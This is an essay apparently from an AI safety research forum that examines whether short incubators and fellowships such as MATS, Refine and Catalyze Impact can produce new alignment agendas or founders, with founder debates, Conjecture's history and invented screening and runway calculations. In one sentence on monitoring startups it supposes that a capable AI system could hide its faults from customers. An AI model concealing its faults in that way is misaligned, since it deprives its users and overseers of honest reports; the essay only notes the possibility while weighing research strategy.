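The interviewees mostly wanted to hire Iterators, and growing organizations also wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted another Connector. One interviewee, asked about one more "big ideas" person, replied that there were already plenty whose ideas weren't very good. But a commenter points out that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small safety organizations exist because one Connector wanted a team to pursue an idea, and that team doesn't need a second person with a different idea.

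Connectors are the people most likely to form a new agenda, and they may have to found an organization to work on it because nobody will hire them to do so. A program good at finding founders could be very valuable to the field if it can find Connectors among them.

Pure Connectors are the hardest type to spot. They often spend a long time absorbing other people's theories before they produce anything important. A few interviewees trusted intelligence measures or programming tests to find them, but most agreed on extended conversation with several experts, usually over some weeks.

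This may be the best evidence for short programs, since three months leaves time for such conversations, which an application form doesn't allow for. It is still only the opinion of people in the field, and the report includes no follow-up on the people these experts picked. The conversations also have to be with people who can judge the work, so meetings with business mentors wouldn't be enough.

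Yams, Jones and colleagues also write that, because the skills take years to develop and the research phase at MATS lasts 10 weeks, "identification does a lot of the heavy lifting". They find it more reliable to admit people who are already 90 percent of the way there. So much of the identification happens before MATS has spent any time with the participants. For Connectors, they warn against overweighting short-term outputs and say that MATS should be more like a residency than a bootcamp.

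In the comments under Kidd's post, one MATS mentor described spending three months of a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. This led to some blog posts but nothing very legible, and the mentor believes it encouraged deeper thinking later on. For a recent MATS cohort, the mentor chose people who would be happy to do the same. But participants' careers benefit most from legible results, even when their mentor would prefer them to think.

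### Founders without a market

Habryka replied to Kidd in the comments that he wants many more people to found organizations but finds Kidd's arguments weak. A startup with a bad idea usually runs out of customers, whereas a safety organization with a bad idea can continue for as long as donors like it. So Habryka thinks founders in AI safety need their own understanding of the core problems far more than founders at Y Combinator do.

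He would most like to see organizations founded by people who have shown this understanding in public writing, or who have had a mentor with good judgment for a substantial time. He also notes that the best founders often developed their ideas while running an organization. If we just encourage young people to start something "in AI Safety", he expects many of them to build loosely related businesses, such as a company that sells the big laboratories reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which AI companies train their models. He guesses that this mostly makes things worse, but he isn't confident.

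Kidd answered that he knew of only two such startups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. He was also much more pessimistic than Kidd about seven organizations that Kidd was particularly excited about, including Goodfire and Transluce, and suggested that a panel could judge in five years how well they had turned out. If experienced people can't agree about organizations that already exist, they will find it even harder to agree about a founder ten weeks into a program.

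The two men also differ on how founders should show their understanding. Kidd agrees that founders should work through their ideas thoroughly, but doesn't think they have to publish research or write on forums to do so. Another commenter asked how anyone could identify good strategic thinking, since the criteria seemed fuzzy. Public writing gives a funder something to read and lets strangers find mistakes. But it favors people who write well, and a reader who shares the writer's assumptions may mistake agreement for good judgment on the writer's part.

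Another commenter objected that the best reason to found something is that everyone else has missed a problem, and that incubators, pitches and rounds of feedback are a poor way to find such a problem because they mostly return what people already believe. Kidd replied that feedback on pitches can expose blind spots, and that many funders have long lists of things they want someone to build. Those lists are a great help to an Amplifier, who can take an idea from one and build a good organization, but they don't help our researcher, because her idea isn't on any of them.

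Habryka told Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they wanted to help others do something they had never done well themselves. He thinks Y Combinator worked because founders ran it. He was tentatively excited about Surplus and praised the software platforms Chen had already built. By the same standard, an agenda incubator needs to be run by someone who has formed a good agenda. Such a person could probably also tell whether a participant dropped an idea for a good reason, but few people qualify, and they have their own research to do.

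### Whether MATS participants got better

The argument between Kidd and Habryka became most heated over MATS itself. Kidd said MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. Habryka thought it obvious that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that by the end of a program half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said that, in his experience, this was incorrect.

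Kidd pointed out that MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. The rate fell mostly because more people applied. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports 31 participants in that cohort, which implies fewer than a hundred applicants at a 33 percent acceptance rate. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025.

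If the new applicants are about as good as the old ones and MATS can tell strong applicants from weak ones, a lower acceptance rate means better participants. Habryka doubts both conditions. He thinks a program that offers money, prestige and a route into highly paid jobs attracts people who learn to look good to its selectors. He would expect the acceptance rate to fall in that case, and he says a rising rate would have been evidence against his view. Kidd relied more on mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a programming test, which he said had all risen consistently. He didn't claim that the acceptance rates settled the matter.

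Later data support neither of them very well. MATS (2026) analyzed its own selection records in an unsigned report dated May 10. Average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the sixth to ninth cohorts (roughly mid-2024 to early 2026). They may have risen before that, and mentors may simply compare participants with others in the same cohort, which could hide a decline. Mentors rate AI safety knowledge and mission alignment as well as research skill, but the ratings all move together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression. So we can't use them to tell whether participants understand the strategic questions that Habryka cares about.

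In three MATS cohorts, CodeSignal scores helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors rated people afterwards. We should partly expect this if MATS had already turned away most people with low scores. But the rest of the application didn't predict the ratings well either. Together, the application data explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentor ratings in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts.

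A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth also had more very weak participants. Another commenter suggested that the first programs drew on people who had thought about AI safety for years, and that later ones had fewer such people left to admit. This seems the most plausible explanation, because it fits with participants getting better at machine learning while fewer of them arrive with their own views. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out research, and considers this good.

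The number of strong Connectors matters more for agenda formation than the quality of the median participant. Kidd thinks Connectors have become a smaller share of participants, though their number has generally risen. That could easily be true, because if the program grew from 31 people to about 100, the share of Connectors could fall by two-thirds before their number fell. But this is Kidd's impression, and he gives no count.

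### A screening example

Suppose 100 people enter a short program, and 10 of them would form a sound agenda if someone supported them for long enough. At the end, the organizers use everything they have seen to decide who should get more money. They choose 70 percent of the 10 and 30 percent of the other 90.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would form a sound agenda | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Would not | 27 | 63 | 90 |
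| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

So 34 people pass, and 7 of them, about 21 percent, deserve to. That is twice the rate expected from choosing at random, but the organizers still back 27 people they shouldn't and turn away 3 good candidates.

These numbers are invented, and the test may be more accurate than a real one would be. Given one person who would form a sound agenda and one who wouldn't, it scores the first higher 70 percent of the time, counting ties as half. MATS's formula for scoring applicants does about as well (68 percent) at predicting which finalists at least one mentor will want. But mentors choose within the same admissions round, while a sound agenda might take years to appear. A test with no predictive value that still passed 34 people would reject, on average, between 6 and 7 of the 10 good candidates.

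Whether losing 3 people is acceptable depends on what else the money could fund. Suppose the program lasts three months and everyone who passes gets another three years of support. The program uses 25 researcher-years and the support uses 102, so the funder gets 7 agendas for 127 researcher-years, or about 18 researcher-years each. Supporting all 100 people for three years without the program would use 300 researcher-years and produce all 10 agendas. The program saves 173 researcher-years and loses 3 agendas, or about 58 researcher-years saved per agenda lost.

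If another 100 equally promising people are waiting to apply, the funder should accept the loss and run the program again, because 58 researcher-years would produce about three more agendas. But if the first group already includes nearly everyone who could form an agenda, the funder has to decide whether a sound agenda is worth more than 58 years of some other kind of research. Strong Connectors seem to be rare, so this second case may be closer to the truth, and someone who thinks a single agenda could decide whether alignment succeeds would probably choose the agenda.

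The example also treats the 3 lost people as typical of the 10. Suppose instead that 5 of the 10 have ideas that show promise early and 5 have ideas that look confused for a long time. If the test passes 90 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, it still passes 70 percent overall, but it loses five people with slow ideas for every one with fast ideas. Running the program again won't fully make up for this, because it will lose the same kind of person each time.

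### What happens to people who fail

The loss is smaller if people who fail can carry on in some other way. MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they are more likely to get through the early stages. The analysis couldn't separate people who had improved from people who were just more determined, but it suggests that one rejection doesn't always end a person's chances.

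Failing a short program may lead some researchers to give up. Yale EA, a student group that runs a fellowship on effective altruism, found no evidence after two years that its interview scores predicted later engagement. It saw little point in measuring how engaged rejected applicants became, because it suspected that rejection itself made people less likely to get involved. An alignment program has the same problem. If a researcher fails and gives up, the organizers will see someone who never formed an agenda and may conclude that their test works.

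Her alternatives also depend on her type. A good Iterator who fails one test can apply to many other teams. But yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed funders of independent research, who wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Other funders might therefore turn down a Connector who fails the program, for much the same reason. She could take an ordinary job and work on her idea for five hours a week, as Benson-Tilsen suggests, though he doubts that this works for most people.

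In *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, also from November 2025, Habryka argues for quick rejections because people who leave early lose less time, and those who have invested a lot before being asked to leave sometimes become a group's worst enemies. He is writing about communities such as LessWrong, where he says it's usually obvious who won't fit in. One commenter doubts that anyone can tell so early with high confidence, and the organizers in our example can't, since about 1 in 22 of the people they reject would have formed a sound agenda. They could still tell people early that the program won't fund them, as long as they add that three months wasn't long enough to find out whether the idea was any good.

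## The case that an agenda can be formed after founding

Three months may not show whether our researcher's idea about goals is any good, but perhaps she doesn't have to know that before she founds an organization. Even if agendas take years to form, as some people argue, those years may not have to come first, because her first agenda is only a draft. If she founds something now, she gets money, colleagues who can argue with her every day, and a reason to stick with one line of work long enough to learn from it.

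Habryka's remark that the best founders often developed their ideas while running an organization gives this view some support. But he added in the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders* that even this isn't a great predictor, and that he doesn't know what is. It's also unclear from his remark how much those founders already understood when they started.

### Productive mistakes

A first draft of an agenda will probably be wrong. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) argues that this is normal, because research advances through partly right ideas that people later correct or mostly discard. Shimi, the same adamShimi who divided alignment into conceptual and applied work, wouldn't have bet on any alignment proposal of the time, yet he thought the field was making progress.

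Copernicus's sun-centered system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. The mathematician Goro Shimura wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes in the right direction, and their conjecture later became the route to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi sees something similar in startups. Paul Graham observed that nearly all the most successful startups seemed lame when they launched. When Graham hears a lame-sounding idea, he therefore asks what it might grow into.

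Shimi looked at alignment research in the same way. He disagreed with the usual statement of ELK and with each proposed solution, but he saw that ELK had pushed people to solve the problem or explain why nobody could. He was also unsure about Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds would settle on the same high-level concepts. He still thought it gave people a new way to think about how fragile human values are. He guessed that the field had 5 to 15 years, and wanted it to make as many productive mistakes as possible and learn from them quickly.

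But we remember Taniyama's mistakes because they were productive. Shimi admits that most strange new ideas will be garbage, and Shimura said he had tried to imitate Taniyama and found good mistakes hard to make. A founder needs some way to notice when her own mistake is unproductive, and in conceptual work that could take years.

The essay also supports patience with unfinished ideas more than it supports founding. Shimi calls most of the projects he likes by a single researcher's first name, which suggests that people can make productive mistakes without an organization. He wants variety because each researcher is good at finding only some kinds of evidence. An organization could bring together researchers with different strengths, but it could also employ four of them to work on one founder's mistaken idea.

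Shimi had a stake in this. He worked at Conjecture, a company that had announced its launch the day before he published his essay, and he was going to manage its program for independent conceptual researchers.

### Starting with a smaller problem

AE Studio, a software consultancy that funds its own research, wants more companies to build safety products. Its examples include a firm that attacks a client's AI system to find its weaknesses and one that monitors the system continuously. Supporters of alignment startups also see them as a way to work up to harder problems. A founder who can't tell whether she is making progress on alignment as a whole can pick a smaller problem and let customers tell her whether she has solved it. Later, with more money and an experienced team, she can take on a larger one.

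Forming an agenda after founding could work well for a monitoring company. Its customers would complain about the failures it missed, and after a few years it would have records of how those failures changed as models improved. Someone might find a better research question in those records. But customers can't complain about a fault that a capable system hides from them, so the company would learn much less about hidden faults, which are the larger problem, than about the failures customers notice.

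The small problem may not lead to the large one, either. Benson-Tilsen's warning about designing components applies to a startup that sells one part of a safe AI, and the revenue gives the company a reason not to check whether the difficulty has just moved elsewhere.

Our researcher also couldn't sell a small version of her theory of goals. She would have to sell something else and fund the theory from the profits, or find investors who don't mind waiting.

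### Conjecture's first two years

Conjecture, based in London, found such investors and published its plans at several stages. Its April 2022 launch announcement described its agenda as "still actively evolving" and named three directions (Conjecture, 2022). The company would treat language models as simulators, which can produce many characters without having goals of their own. It would look for ways to apply mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, to models with many billions of parameters. It would also study the history and philosophy of alignment, partly to recover ideas that had been abandoned too quickly.

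Conjecture's announcement gave a reason for each of its three research directions and some idea of what to do. It didn't set priorities among them or explain how a result in one would affect the others. So Conjecture had the beginnings of three agendas. Its founders had clearer views about the future than about their own research. They expected AGI soon and thought it would probably come from modern machine learning.

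In a November review of its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) judged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. The interpretability team had proposed that a neural network's basic units might be regions called polytopes instead of single neurons, but had so far found almost no practical use for the idea. An essay on simulators was popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about such models didn't find it helpful. The company had decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda because its funding was limited, and was drafting a plan to connect its separate lines of work.

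Three months later, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed a quite different agenda. The company now wanted to build systems that solve problems in humanlike steps and contain as few parts as possible that nobody understands, so that people could predict the limits of what the systems can do. Conjecture had stopped aiming directly at an aligned AGI and chosen a problem it considered far simpler, which it hoped would be a step toward alignment.

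In a review of Conjecture's first two years, Connor Leahy (2024), one of its three founders, says the first ideas for this agenda came in late summer 2022, about five months after the company formed, and became clearer around the end of that year. It then took another year of work before the company was sure of them.

If Conjecture had been in a three-month accelerator, its demo day would have come in June 2022, before anyone there had the idea it later committed to. Investors would have heard about simulators and interpretability. Conjecture's history is fairly good evidence that people can found an organization first and find their agenda afterwards. It also fits the view that agendas form slowly, because a full-time team needed almost two years to find one. Most of the founders and early staff had already worked with large language models at the research group EleutherAI, so they began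 those two years with relevant experience.

During its search, Conjecture had problems that a lone researcher with a grant would mostly have avoided. Senior staff spent much more time than they expected on alignment funders. Conjecture considered it worse that it had spent a few months making its research too legible to those funders, which slowed the research. In the same eight months, it also hired people, built its own software infrastructure and ran Refine, its incubator for independent researchers.

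The company concluded that it should work faster, so it replaced long projects with short cycles. It said its interpretability team had learned more in two months than in the previous six. That seems to count against the slow view, but it is weaker evidence about someone looking for the right definition of a goal than about interpretability researchers, who can run experiments on models. The first ideas for cognitive emulation also seem to have come shortly before most of those fast months.

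It is hard to know whether the second agenda was better than the first. Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. In early 2024, Leahy wrote that the company had never been so certain it had a path forward, but he was looking for business partners in the same post. That December, Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *Conjecture*, presented a roadmap for "cognitive software". Leahy stopped being chief executive in 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. His move doesn't show that the agenda failed.

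We also can't rely on organizations' later accounts to show how unfinished their first agendas were. Conjecture later wrote on its website that it had set out from the start to solve the control problem. Its launch announcement doesn't use that term, but discusses alignment, deception and value learning, among other things. "The control problem" can be another name for alignment, so the later description isn't necessarily false. But Leahy's 2024 review treats control as a smaller problem, which the company focused on because nobody had a solution to alignment. Someone who read only the website would think the founders had known all along what they were looking for.

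### AE Studio and MIRI

AE Studio changed its plans even more than Conjecture did. In 2016 it set out to build a profitable consultancy, start other companies on the side and sell them, and put the profits into brain-computer interfaces. It hoped these devices would make people wise and capable enough to solve problems such as alignment. It later came to expect advanced AI too soon for this plan to work, and began working on alignment directly. It published ten ideas, which it called "first-pass best guesses" and not an official agenda, and planned to offer small prizes for other people's ideas.

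The company had about 150 people by then and made a profit from consulting, so it didn't have to persuade donors or investors to pay for the change. But the old plan still influenced the new one. Five of the ten ideas draw directly on neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces, including one to train AI systems on signals from people's brains. Perhaps AE Studio's unusual knowledge let it see promising approaches that others had missed, as Wentworth would hope. It may also have looked for alignment problems where its expertise made them easiest to find, rather than where the most important ones were.

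MIRI also diversified mainly because of shorter timelines. Both organizations were responding to news about AI progress, so their histories show that an organization can survive a change of plan, but not that founding one helps people discover that their plan is wrong. Conjecture's history is better evidence for the second claim.

All three organizations also lasted long enough to change. A group that raised $300,000, spent it on its first idea and closed might leave no written record. If twenty such groups had closed for each one that found a better agenda, these three histories would look the same. A fair test would follow every alignment organization founded in a given year, including those that closed.

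### What makes an agenda hard to change

A researcher with a flexible personal grant can drop her agenda quickly, but a founder has employees whom she probably hired to work on it. In its first year, Conjecture needed people who could study the inside of large models. It then adopted an agenda that tried to rely on such models as little as possible, and many of its interpretability researchers left. Employees who stay can also make revision harder, since someone who has spent a year on a method will sincerely see more promise in it than an outsider would.

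Management also takes up the founder's time, and it may tempt her away from the hard problem. If Wentworth's Carol ran an organization, she could flinch from the problem and turn to hiring or payroll, and everyone would agree she was doing something useful.

A nonprofit's founder has usually told donors what she will do with their money. A donor who paid for interpretability might well agree to pay for a theory of goals instead, because he wasn't expecting a financial return from either. But she has to ask him, and when she next needs money he may want to know what happened to the first project. Since a nonprofit without revenue has to raise money repeatedly, its founder may keep a weak agenda that produces something to show each year.

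Investors may accept more changes of plan, as long as the changes seem likely to make money. Conjecture chose to be a for-profit company because it expected to raise money quickly and keep its freedom to do research. It hoped to attract enough investors that it could choose those who supported its mission, and to give researchers the security to develop ideas over years. The founders kept complete control of the company so that investors couldn't outvote them, but the company would still need more money later.

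Conjecture's research and its products moved closer together. In November 2022, Conjecture planned a separately branded product arm, Lemma Labs, which was not meant to take resources from the research. By February 2024, Leahy was calling cognitive emulation "the AI businesses actually want to buy", and the company was working with its first enterprise customers. It has also looked for partners for a programming product, which Conjecture's *Tactics* presents as the foundation of cognitive emulation.

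Leahy isn't surprised that a good way to make AI reliable would also attract customers. He could be right, since a business that needs ten tasks done in order has a good reason to want a predictable system. But a company that had changed its research to suit customers would probably say the same thing. And if the idea behind the product turned out to be a dead end for safety, the company would have to choose between dropping it and keeping its customers.

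AE Studio avoids much of this because its consulting income doesn't depend on what its alignment team finds. But few researchers would want to build a consultancy first, and our researcher might spend years on it before returning to her question about goals.

### How founding uses up runway

Our researcher might have less time to think after founding than before. With $300,000, she can work alone for three years at $100,000 a year. If she instead starts a team of four at $150,000 per person, including overheads, she spends $600,000 a year and the money lasts six months. Conjecture had its first ideas for its later agenda after about five months.

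The team does more research each month than she would alone. If she spends half her time on management and fundraising and the other three work on research full time, they do 3.5 person-months of research every month, or 21 over six months. That is still less than the 36 she could do alone, and only 3 of the 21 are hers.

Suppose the team then has a chance *p* of raising another $1.5 million, which would keep it going for 30 more months. Colleagues may also be more or less useful than the founder for forming the agenda, so let *c* be the value of a colleague's month compared with one of hers. The team is worth 0.5 + 3*c* founder-months per month, and it lasts 6 + 30*p* months on average. Founding does at least as well as working alone if

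(0.5 + 3*c*)(6 + 30*p*) ≥ 36.

| Value of a colleague's month | Chance of raising $1.5 million needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 founder-month | 14% |
| 1/2 founder-month | 40% |
| 1/4 founder-month | 76% |
| 1/6 founder-month | 100% |

She has only a suspicion that she can't yet explain well. If her agenda were clear enough to divide into tasks, a month of a new colleague's work might be worth nearly as much as a month of hers, and founding would be a good bet even with a small chance of more money. But if a colleague's month is worth less than a sixth of hers, founding is the worse choice even if she is certain to get the money.

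These numbers are invented, and *c* could also be greater than 1. A colleague who finds a fatal flaw in the second month might save her two years. But $1.5 million is a lot to raise after six months. In the 2012 accelerator figures, fewer than half of an average program's graduates raised even $350,000 within a year, enough to fund this team for seven months.

She would also have to start raising the money well before the first $300,000 ran out, perhaps in the third or fourth month. By then she would have had about as much time as an accelerator would have given her, and she would be pitching an unfinished idea. Founding gives her more time to form the agenda only if someone pays for that time before she has much to show.

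She could instead found the organization and hire nobody for two years. She would have spent $200,000 by then, and the remaining $100,000 would pay for one colleague for eight months. She would give up some of the benefits of founding, but she would know much better whom to hire.

### When founding first can work

An agenda can form after founding if running the organization helps the founder's thinking more than it hinders it. This probably requires a co-founder who likes management and can take over most of it. In the MATS report's terms, a Connector might look for an Amplifier. It also requires funders who know that the agenda they are funding is provisional. Conjecture was right to tell people at the start that its agenda was still evolving, because a founder who promises a particular result will find it much harder to admit that she was asking the wrong question.

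Alignment research has no market test, so someone has to notice when the draft agenda is failing. Conjecture's staff severely criticized their own work after eight months, which many organizations never do. In a team of four, the critic has to understand the founder's idea well and be willing to tell her that it doesn't work, even at the risk of being fired.

Our researcher should therefore look for one such person before looking for a team. If she can't find one, she would probably do better to take the $300,000, keep working alone, and show her ideas to people who don't depend on her for a salary.

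## What short alignment incubators have produced

Refine, Adam Shimi's incubator at Conjecture, is the most direct test of whether a short program can produce an alignment agenda. From August to October 2022, it paid five people to find new approaches to the alignment problem, gave them a full-time critic, and didn't require them to found an organization.

### How Refine worked

When Conjecture called for applicants to Refine, Shimi complained that no program existed to create independent conceptual researchers. MATS and AI Safety Camp mostly placed newcomers under researchers who already had an agenda. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that people who learn the field this way absorb their mentor's picture of the problem and then struggle to explore a very different one. Refine therefore had a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who was supposed to see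 the value and the faults in almost any approach.

Participants got about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing. Stipends for the whole cohort came to roughly $45,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the program, and nobody took equity.

The plan began with two weeks on the history of science and on how researchers can know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks, participants would repeatedly propose ideas and discuss each one's assumptions, useful parts and failings with Shimi. If an idea could be developed further, the participant would work on the questions the discussion had raised; otherwise they would write up what they had learned and start on another. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's builder and breaker game, with somebody else playing the breaker.

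Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Hubinger, agreed to read some of the work at the end of Refine and say whether it excited them. Shimi wanted no one to judge the work before then, because he thought constant evaluation wears people down. So Refine had no investors, customers or demo day. It was as short as an accelerator but dropped most of the other features that worry people who think agendas form slowly.

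### Zero out of five

Shimi wanted Refine to produce conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published a few weeks after the program ended, he put the result at 0 out of 5 participants. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing a bet. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (bringing people and resources into the field). The fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

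Refine did better by the standard in its call for applicants, that each participant should end with a bet worth funding for another six months. Two of the five may have met that standard, and perhaps a third did later. Shimi's main target, more people like Christiano and Wentworth, was much harder. Wentworth might have missed it after three months, since he took about a year to settle on alignment and agency.

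Participants published about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and Shimi found some of them exciting. The list under AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* shows their range. Paul Bricman wrote about tying a model's internal representations to human ones. Chin Ze Shen asked whether we could approach AI safety like an engineering safety problem, and also wrote "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time". Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel contributed "All the posts I will never write". The titles suggest that participants were still changing their minds after twelve weeks, which we would expect if agendas take years to form, but also if these participants were never going to form one.

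In an exit survey, all of Refine's participants said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although he also got negative feedback. A program can evidently miss its target completely and still get excellent reviews, so we should be careful with the participant surveys that other incubators report.

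### Why Refine missed its target

Shimi's explanation begins with recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so most applicants had similar backgrounds. He thought he could not have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist without looking for one.

He also thought he should have selected harder for people who wanted to work on conceptual alignment immediately, could cope with the strain of independent research, came up with their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the five participants did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one.

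Finally, he thought the program had spent too much time on two of his own theories and on feedback, and too little on helping people build a detailed model of the alignment problem. Participants did get one in the end, but he thought his feedback on their ideas would have been far more effective if they had started with one. He would now begin with exercises, attempts to find holes in existing models, and a tour of current research.

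Shimi doesn't name the three-month length as a cause, but his complaint about the program's structure is related to time. The plan in the call for applicants was to spend the whole first month on models of alignment and the main existing approaches. By July, Shimi had cut this introduction to two weeks and moved some of the material into a reading group before the program started. In a twelve-week program, each extra week of grounding leaves one less week for developing ideas. A longer program could have had more of both. Shimi would probably reply that better exercises could get people to the same point faster, and nothing that happened at Refine rules this out.

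The result of 0 out of 5 after three months could mean that the participants needed more time or that Shimi needed to select different people. To find out which, someone would have had to support the same five people for another two years and then count again.

Five people is also a very small sample. If one in ten participants in a program like Refine developed a radically different agenda, a cohort of five would produce none 59 percent of the time. Even if the rate were 45 percent, about one cohort in twenty would produce none. So the result is strong evidence only against the view that most participants would succeed. It does suggest that removing the investors and the demo day isn't enough to reliably produce original agendas within three months.

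### Whether Refine found founders

Perhaps Refine was better at finding founders than at producing agendas. Shimi's first selection criterion was that people should be "relentlessly resourceful", Paul Graham's phrase for good startup founders. One of the five left with a field-building project in mind. Gietelink Oldenziel was later involved with the ILIAD conference, but Shimi doesn't say who had the field-building project, so it may not have been Gietelink Oldenziel's, and ILIAD may not have grown out of it.

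It is hard to credit Refine with its participants' later careers. When the program started, two of the five were already deeply involved in the field, and two more had thought about alignment a lot on their own. People like that might well start an organization or a conference without an incubator. The participants thought Refine was better than the alternative, which is some evidence that it helped. But they could better judge what they would otherwise have done that autumn than over the next four years.

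Shimi decided not to plan another cohort of Refine because a better version would have taken more effort, he thought MATS was doing a great job of training conceptual researchers, and he wanted to return to his own research. He had also come to doubt that creating new researchers was the right target. A commenter pointed out that MATS put less emphasis on radically new agendas. Shimi replied that other programs now covered much of what Refine had offered, and that MATS's main gap was probably in reaching very different kinds of people.

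Another commenter asked whether MATS or any similar program had statistics on how many conceptual researchers it had produced. Shimi didn't know of any, so there was no way to tell whether 0 out of 5 was a bad result or a normal one.

### Catalyze Impact's pilot

Shimi wanted participants to find an agenda during the program. Catalyze Impact, which ran its pilot two years later, wanted at least one founder in each team to arrive with one. It asked applicants to have a preliminary plan or agenda, which they could develop further during the program, or to be willing to work with someone who had one.

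In its original plan, Catalyze Impact asked for $635,000 to host up to 20 people. It would judge proposals on their path to impact, their scalability and the opinion of an expert panel. Our researcher's suspicion about goals would probably do badly on the first two. Catalyze also thought it fairly likely that many of the new organizations would have little impact, partly because their agendas might prove less useful than expected. It listed ways to reduce the risk of poor co-founder fit or a lack of money, but the only measure it listed against weak agendas was having experts vet the proposals.

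Ryan Kidd of MATS gave Catalyze a small grant at this stage and advised it without pay. He saw it as the obvious way to help MATS graduates who wanted to found something but had no co-founder. One of his reservations was that two of the three people running it had little experience founding or growing organizations. He also wondered whether the field had enough senior research talent to fill many new organizations, and suggested a small trial first.

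Catalyze Impact had raised about $130,000 by mid-2024 and ran a reduced program as a trial. More than 200 people applied. In November and December, participants worked on joint projects online to test whether they could work together, and Catalyze then chose which teams to bring to London in January. Participants could ask for a stipend. The final test was scheduled for early February 2025, when nonprofits would put proposals to a circle of donors and companies would pitch to investors. Catalyze considered $50,000 to $300,000 enough to launch a nonprofit. Founders who met in November therefore had about three months before they asked for money.

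The descriptions that Catalyze Impact published of the eleven organizations show what kind of work came out of this:

| Type of work | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Testing AI systems or keeping them under control | Wiser Human, Luthien, Anchor Research |
| Automating safety research | Lyra Research, an unnamed company founded by Jacques Thibodeau |
| Learning from brains | Netholabs, Aintelope |
| Supporting people inside AI companies | More Light, AI Leadership Collective |
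| Hardware security | TamperSec |
| New research methods | Live Theory |

Only Live Theory clearly had a conceptual agenda. Its founder, Sahil, thinks that ideas such as deception and power-seeking are hard to capture in a single abstract definition, so he wants to use AI to produce theories that adapt to each context. Even Live Theory planned to begin with experiments in interface design, because they give fast feedback. About four people were already spending much of their time on the project, so the pilot probably didn't produce the agenda.

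Aintelope is harder to classify. Its theory is that mechanisms found in brains, such as fear and maternal bonding, could make AI systems behave safely, but it planned to test this by simulation and publish two or three papers within the year. Counting it as conceptual too would bring the total to two out of eleven. We don't know how many conceptual researchers applied, so this doesn't show that the program turned them away.

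The eleven also started at very different stages. TamperSec, which is building a tamper-proof box for AI hardware, had been working full-time since September 2024 with support from several other organizations. Ronak Mehta, who founded Lyra Research, chose his direction while filling in his application.

Catalyze reported that participants thought the program had helped them found their organizations about 11 months sooner on average. After the London phase, 85 percent said their time there had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But participants had to guess how long they would have taken alone, soon after a program they had enjoyed, and 11 months is a long time to save in a three-month program. Even if the estimate is accurate, it measures only how soon an organization exists, not whether its agenda is good.

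Luthien raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's donors within two months of starting. Wiser Human asked for $400,000 and received $15,000. Cecilia Callas, a co-founder of AI Leadership Collective, planned a fellowship for employees of AI companies. She seems to have changed direction soon after founding the organization, since a few months later she had seed funding for a communications project instead.

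In autumn 2025, Catalyze Impact planned to run several programs a year from 2026. By March 2026, according to the copy of its program page in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, it was focusing on customized one-to-one support for founders. It had incubated about 15 organizations by then, roughly four more than in the pilot, and most had raised "6 or 7 figures". Its original goal was for at least 30 percent of them to raise more than $1 million within a year. We can't tell whether it met this goal, because six or seven figures could mean anything from $100,000 to almost $10 million. The count of 15 also doesn't show how many still exist.

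### Coordinal and Luthien

Mehta and Jai Dhyani, two of the pilot's founders, joined just after finishing the same MATS cohort but had very different results. Mehta's first co-founder match at Catalyze ended in late January 2025. He then partnered with Thibodeau, whose company had nearly the same aim, and they started Coordinal Research to build a platform that would run AI safety experiments automatically.

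In May 2026, Mehta published a postmortem of his Catalyze Impact startup. The company had spent most of the first half of 2025 on demos and grant applications, and none of the applications succeeded. An investor then put in $125,000 in exchange for future equity. Mehta found this far too little, because more than half would go on computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't pay two salaries in the San Francisco area for more than six months. He and his co-founder Thibodeau split up in October, and a partnership with another co-founder lasted from November to late January. In April 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving declined to fund his $1 million budget, citing his lack of research experience, and he wound the company down.

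Catalyze listed Coordinal as one of its three most promising graduates and credited members of its donor circle with $110,000 of seed funding. Mehta says the main funder rejected both his and Thibodeau's pitches at Catalyze, but came back after someone from a co-working space reintroduced them and Mehta spent three hours on an email. Catalyze can still claim some credit for the first meeting, and Mehta said in 2025 that he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the program.

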